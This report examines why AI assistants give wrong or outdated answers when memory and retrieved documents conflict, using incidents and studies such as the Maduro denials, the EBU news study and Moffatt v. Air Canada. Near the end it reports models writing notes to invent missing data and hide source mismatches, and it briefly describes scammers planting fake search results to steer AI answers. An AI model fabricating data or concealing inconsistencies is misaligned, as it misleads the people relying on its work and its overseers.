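The least reliable number is a, because it depends on how many notes employees have already seen. If notes appeared beside most answers and a fell from 0.5 to 0.05, the note about the email would be worth $2 instead of $20. A company can estimate a by counting how often employees open the linked document or contact its owner after reading a note. A low count may mean that employees are tired of the notes or that the notes were irrelevant, so someone should read a sample before changing the rule.

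### Three answers to the expenses question

In each case below, the employee's trip ended on June 12, 2026, and she asks how long she has to claim her expenses.

**No flag.** She asks on June 15. The filter has removed last year's handbook, and only the current policy remains.

> You have 45 days from the last day of your trip, so please file your claim by July 27, 2026. (Source: travel policy 2026-1)

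The answer leaves out the 60 days in the old handbook and the 30 days common elsewhere. If she had written "I thought I had 60 days", the assistant should have added that the limit changed on January 1, because otherwise she would probably wonder which number is right.

**A short note.** She asks on July 2. The search also returns a June 29 email from the finance department that mentions a 30-day limit, but the company's files contain no amended policy.

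> Under travel policy 2026-1, you have 45 days to file, until July 27. A finance department email from June 29 mentions a 30-day limit, but I couldn't find a policy that makes this change. If you file by July 12, you will meet both deadlines.

This note identifies both sources and which one the answer follows, and it gives her a date that is safe whichever source is right. With a shorter note, such as "Policies may change, so please verify this information", she wouldn't know what to verify.

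**A hand-off.** She asks on July 20. The company's files now contain two versions of the travel policy. Both are marked as in force for June trips, and nothing shows which takes priority.

> I can't confirm your deadline because our files list two versions of the travel policy as in force. Version 2026-1 allows 45 days, which gives you until July 27. Version 2026-2 allows 30 days, and that deadline passed on July 12. I suggest filing your claim today and asking the finance department which version applies. I have also reported the problem to them.

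The advice to file today matters most, because she could miss the July 27 deadline while waiting for a reply. The last sentence should appear only if the software has sent the report.

The software should choose among these three forms because models disclose conflicts inconsistently. It already has the labels that show which versions are in force, so it can give the model both passages and instruct it to mention both. Before sending the answer, the software can check that it includes both numbers and both sources.

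## Failures in deployed systems

Tracing a wrong answer to its cause requires the text the model received, a record of any search, and the answer the model gives without documents. Outsiders who test a public chatbot usually have only the question and the answer, so they cannot tell whether the system did not search, the search returned the wrong page, or the model did not use the right one.

### The denial of Maduro's capture

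On January 3, 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, Wired magazine asked several AI assistants about it. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen," and Perplexity, an AI search service, suggested that such claims came from misinformation. Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's assistant did not make this mistake. News organizations had already published the story, so a search could have found it.

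Both wrong answers matched the models' training data, in which Maduro was still president. The ChatGPT version that Wired used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, and Wired called the errors "expected behavior". The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). It asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. Because OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, the Tow Center blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search rather than stale data.

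That is the most plausible explanation, but the retest doesn't prove it. Far more pages about the capture existed by January 5, and OpenAI may also have corrected this answer. Marcus suspected a correction when he tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after Wired did and found the problem gone. The public record doesn't show whether ChatGPT searched on January 3. Perplexity's error has a partial explanation. Its spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, the system then spent less computing power on the question, which could have left it with old data.

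Perplexity's answer described Maduro as president "as of late 2025", and CJR calls it technically accurate because of that date. This is generous, since the same answer flatly denied that the US had invaded.

Chatbots made similar mistakes in 2024, when fewer of them could search well. Five hours after the shooting at a Trump rally that July, ChatGPT described reports of an assassination attempt as misinformation, according to Futurism's *Newsflash, Buddy*. In the hour after President Biden left the presidential race, most of the popular chatbots either denied it or declined to answer, according to Benton Institute's *A week of nonstop breaking political news stumps AI chatbots*.

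### Deciding whether to search

Chatbots don't search for every question because a search takes time and computing power. Software decides from the wording and context of the question whether to run one, and AI companies don't disclose how. The decision is hard because a model has to judge from old data whether the world has changed since.

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy commercial chatbots lose without search. For 14 days in February 2026, they asked the chatbots multiple-choice questions about each day's BBC news. On questions about the US and Canada, the chatbots answered 89% to 97% correctly with search and 51% to 61% without it, where guessing would score 20%. The loss ranged from 31 percentage points for GPT-5 to 46 for Grok 4.

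A system should search if:

gain in accuracy × loss from a wrong answer > cost of the search

With a gain of 0.31, searching is worthwhile unless its drawbacks are nearly a third as bad as a wrong answer. When the question is who wrote *Hamlet*, the gain is close to zero, so skipping the search is sensible.

A question that presupposes a surprising recent event is a sign that the model's memory may be out of date, so software could keep the model from denying the event until the system has searched for it. A company's assistant can use a simpler rule. Company policies change, and searching the company's files takes little effort, so the software should search them for every policy question rather than let the model decide whether to search.

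### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

In November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told the model that the year was 2025. It kept answering that it was 2024, rejected his evidence and suggested that he was trying to mislead it, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model's pretraining data ran only through 2024 and that it initially had no internet connection. Once it could search, it gave the correct year and apologized.

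The model followed its memory over the context in this case, at least until the search. In most of the laboratory tests described earlier, a single confident statement was enough to override the model's memory. The current year may be harder to override than a film's director because so much else in the training data fits the old year, and because text that seems to come from the future is usually fiction. Nobody has published a test of this explanation for Gemini 3.

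In practice, the model failed because it had no clock or search tool. Posts on Google's developer forum describe the same difference between products. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right date on Google's consumer site but the wrong year in AI Studio, its site for developers. A reply attributed this to the consumer site's tools. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user of Google's coding tool got invented links from Gemini, while the Gemini website gave current links on the same subject.

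Each of these reports comes from a single user, but they point to a risk that a company building its assistant directly on a provider's model won't get the consumer product's tools. The assistant's software should put today's date in every prompt, because without the date the model can't work out which travel policy is in force or how many of the 45 days remain.

Search Engine World's *According to Google AI* (2025) shows Google's AI search answering incorrectly that it was not 2025. Google had fixed the error by May 30 of that year. It isn't known whether the answer came from the model's weights or from a web page.

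### Jokes taken as fact

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, became known for following retrieved documents that were wrong. In May 2024, they repeated a joke about putting glue on pizza. The model's memory was probably the better source, since its training data would have included many ordinary pizza recipes.

Systems have become better at rejecting some kinds of bad text. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an experiment with the ratings company NewsGuard, popular chatbots mostly rejected false narratives spread by foreign states. AI search summaries did less well but still rejected them more often than not. State propaganda is a relatively easy case because fact-checkers publish corrections that a search can find, which rarely happens for an obscure joke or a mistake in a company's slide deck.

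People can exploit a model's tendency to follow its context by planting false documents. *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) describes scammers who got fake call-center numbers into Google's results this way.

### Outdated answers about the news

Individual incidents don't show how common such errors are. The largest systematic check of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) produced with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity a shared set of 30 questions. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers.

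The EBU study found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers from four assistants. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and 20% of answers had significant accuracy problems. The accuracy figure ranged from 18% to 22% across the assistants. The EBU lists outdated information among the most common accuracy problems, but the 20% also includes invented details and altered quotations, so the share of answers with significant problems due to outdated facts must be lower.

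The table lists five of the answers. The journalists saw only the answers and their links, so the last column gives only the most likely explanation for each failure.

| Assistant | Question | Answer | Source it gave | What probably failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Who is the Pope? | Francis, followed by the date of his death | Wikipedia's article on Francis | The model included the new fact but didn't draw the conclusion |
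| ChatGPT | Who is the Pope? | Francis | A broadcaster's page and Wikipedia's article on that broadcaster | Unclear, because the Wikipedia article was irrelevant |
| Gemini | Why were NASA astronauts stuck in space? | They weren't, and the user may be thinking of science fiction | None | The system answered from memory without searching |
| Copilot | Should I be worried about the bird flu? | A vaccine trial is under way in Oxford | A BBC article from 2006 | The model followed an old document |
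| Gemini | Did Elon Musk do a Nazi salute? | Allegedly, according to Radio France | A satirical radio segment | The model treated satire as reporting |

Francis had died on April 21, and Leo XIV was Pope when the journalists asked. Copilot's answer resembles the behavior that Wallat and colleagues measured, in which models detected that a fact might have changed but didn't use this in their final answer. Among these examples, the clearest sign of memory overriding a retrieved document came from Gemini, which described Donald Trump's re-election as a future possibility while citing a White House page that had the correct information.

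The test may have made some errors more likely, because each question began with a request to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible, which could have steered a search away from better pages. The test also predates the newest models by well over a year. Answers to the BBC's questions had improved since a first round in December 2024, when 31% had significant accuracy problems, compared with 25% in the later test. The improvement may have been larger than these figures suggest, because the first round used paid versions of three of the four assistants.

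### Where news errors come from

In a later and more detailed study, Suzgun and colleagues tested six chatbots on 2,100 questions in six languages. On the full set, Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. When the chatbots answered one day's questions without answer options, their accuracy was about 16 percentage points lower on average.

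Three language models then sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. The last column of the table shows their counts as a share of all 12,600 answers.

| Cause | Share of errors | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| The system found no relevant source | 38.8% | 4.6% |
| It found a related source with different details | 32.7% | 3.9% |
| It had the right information but formatted the answer badly | 9.2% | 1.1% |
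| The model overrode the evidence it had found | 8.2% | 1.0% |
| Other mistakes in reading or applying a source | 11.1% | 1.3% |

A widely reported failure, in which a model sticks to its own view despite the evidence, caused errors in only about one answer in a hundred. Search problems caused more than eight times as many errors. The first row combines searches that found nothing useful with cases in which the system retrieved nothing, so it can't show how often the decision to search was at fault.

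Many errors in the second row resemble the confusion between similar records in Seekr's test. A BBC Hindi article gave Indians' share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, while English-language sources gave 10% to 12%. The chatbots answered from the English sources. They could not detect this inter-context conflict because only one side of it reached the prompt. Hindi questions had the lowest accuracy in every model, at 79% overall, compared with 89% to 91% for the other languages.

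Overrides caused errors in about 1.3% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers, compared with 0.9% for the other five chatbots together. They accounted for 21.2% of its errors, partly because it made few errors of other kinds. The count excludes cases in which a model rightly rejected a bad source, since those answers were correct.

The low figure doesn't apply directly to an enterprise assistant. These questions concerned events a few hours old, so the models had little or nothing in memory that could conflict with a document. A model fine-tuned on last year's handbook has a competing answer in memory.

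### Questions that contain a false claim

ChatGPT and Perplexity rejected a true claim about Maduro. Suzgun and colleagues tested the opposite failure, accepting a false claim, by altering one detail in news questions. One article described the nine victims of a California avalanche, but the altered question asked for that description of the six survivors. Four chatbots that had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4) on the altered ones. GPT-5 accepted the false detail in 64% of cases.

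The scores probably make some chatbots look worse than they were. Claude 4.5 Sonnet pointed out 78% of the false details but got only 46% of the questions right. The paper's text allows for other correct responses, but one of its captions equates a right answer with abstaining. A model could therefore warn the user about the mistake, choose the description that fits the article, and still be marked wrong. The test covered only 100 questions per model, all in English.

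Telling a model to be more skeptical of users would help in the avalanche case but hurt in the Maduro case. In both cases, the system needs to search for the claim in the user's question as well as for the answer. If an employee says she is on day 80 of a 90-day filing limit and asks how to file, the software should look up the limit before the assistant explains the form.

### The Air Canada ruling

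In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to another page on the site, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, applied within the 90 days, and didn't get the reduced fare.

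In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Such a claim requires a duty of care, a misleading statement made negligently, and a customer who lost money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline is responsible for all the information on its website, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot.

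Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. The tribunal said the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its site against another. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that the tribunal priced at C$979.48 with the bereavement discount. The tribunal awarded the difference of C$650.88, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

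The decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* doesn't show what went wrong inside the chatbot, because Air Canada provided no information about how the chatbot worked. The law firm McMillan notes in *A Word of Caution* that it isn't clear whether the chatbot used AI at all. Moffatt's conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the reply seems more likely to have been scripted than generated by a language model. The case is therefore poor evidence about how language models handle conflicting documents.

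The Air Canada ruling is mainly evidence about who pays when an assistant gives a wrong answer. The linked page may well have contained the airline's actual rule, and an assistant that ranks its sources should have followed it. Under the ruling, a link to the right page won't necessarily protect a company if the assistant's answer contradicts that page. But another company might defend itself better, since Air Canada relied on contract terms that it never submitted to the tribunal.

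### United's travel credit

A similar dispute became public in September 2026. Ball (2026), in *This Week in AI Docs*, summarizes an NBC 5 Chicago report about a United Airlines customer who asked the airline's chatbot how long her $200 travel credit would last. According to her screenshot, the chatbot said five years. United later notified her that the credit would expire on September 27, and she said the airline put the actual limit at one year.

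United told the station that the chatbot had given her "the wrong information for her situation", because the expiry date depends on how a customer received the money. Five years may therefore be correct for another kind of credit. In that case, the chatbot applied a valid rule outside its scope, and it should have asked how she got the credit. But United didn't disclose what the chatbot had retrieved. A language model could also have produced the five-year figure from memory or taken it from an old page.

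The airline pointed to a disclaimer that the chatbot's information may not always be complete. It gave the customer a $200 travel certificate after the station became involved. The disclaimer didn't help her because it didn't mention that her type of credit mattered.

### Errors that stay inside companies

Moffatt and the United customer both had a screenshot, money at stake and somewhere outside the company to complain. An employee who gets a wrong expenses deadline from an internal assistant usually takes it up with the finance department, and nobody outside hears of it. Published incidents therefore come mostly from airlines, search engines and questions about the news. They can't show how often enterprise assistants fail, or whether memory or documents cause more of those failures.

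In September 2026, OpenAI released six reports of misconduct by its models during training and evaluation. According to Ball, copies of GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes for later steps of their own work, with instructions to invent missing historical data and hide mismatches between versions of a source. A reader who saw only the finished work might not have noticed, because it would have looked complete and consistent. OpenAI cautions that these reports describe individual cases and don't measure how often such misconduct happens.

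A company can investigate its own errors much better than outsiders can investigate ChatGPT's, provided its software saves the retrieved passages, the model version and the full prompt for every answer. Suppose the assistant told an employee that she had 60 days when the current policy allows 45. Staff could then work through the following checks:

1. Look for the current policy in the saved prompt. If it isn't there, check whether the software ran a search, and then whether the index or the filter left the policy out.
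2. If the policy was there, ask the question again with that policy as the only document. If the answer changes to 45, another passage, such as the old handbook, probably caused the error.
3. If the answer is still 60, ask again with no documents. If the model gives 60 from its weights too, the fine-tuned fact probably prevailed over the policy. If it gives some other number, the model may have misread the policy or taken the 60 from elsewhere in the prompt.

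Staff should run each check several times and in the employee's own words.
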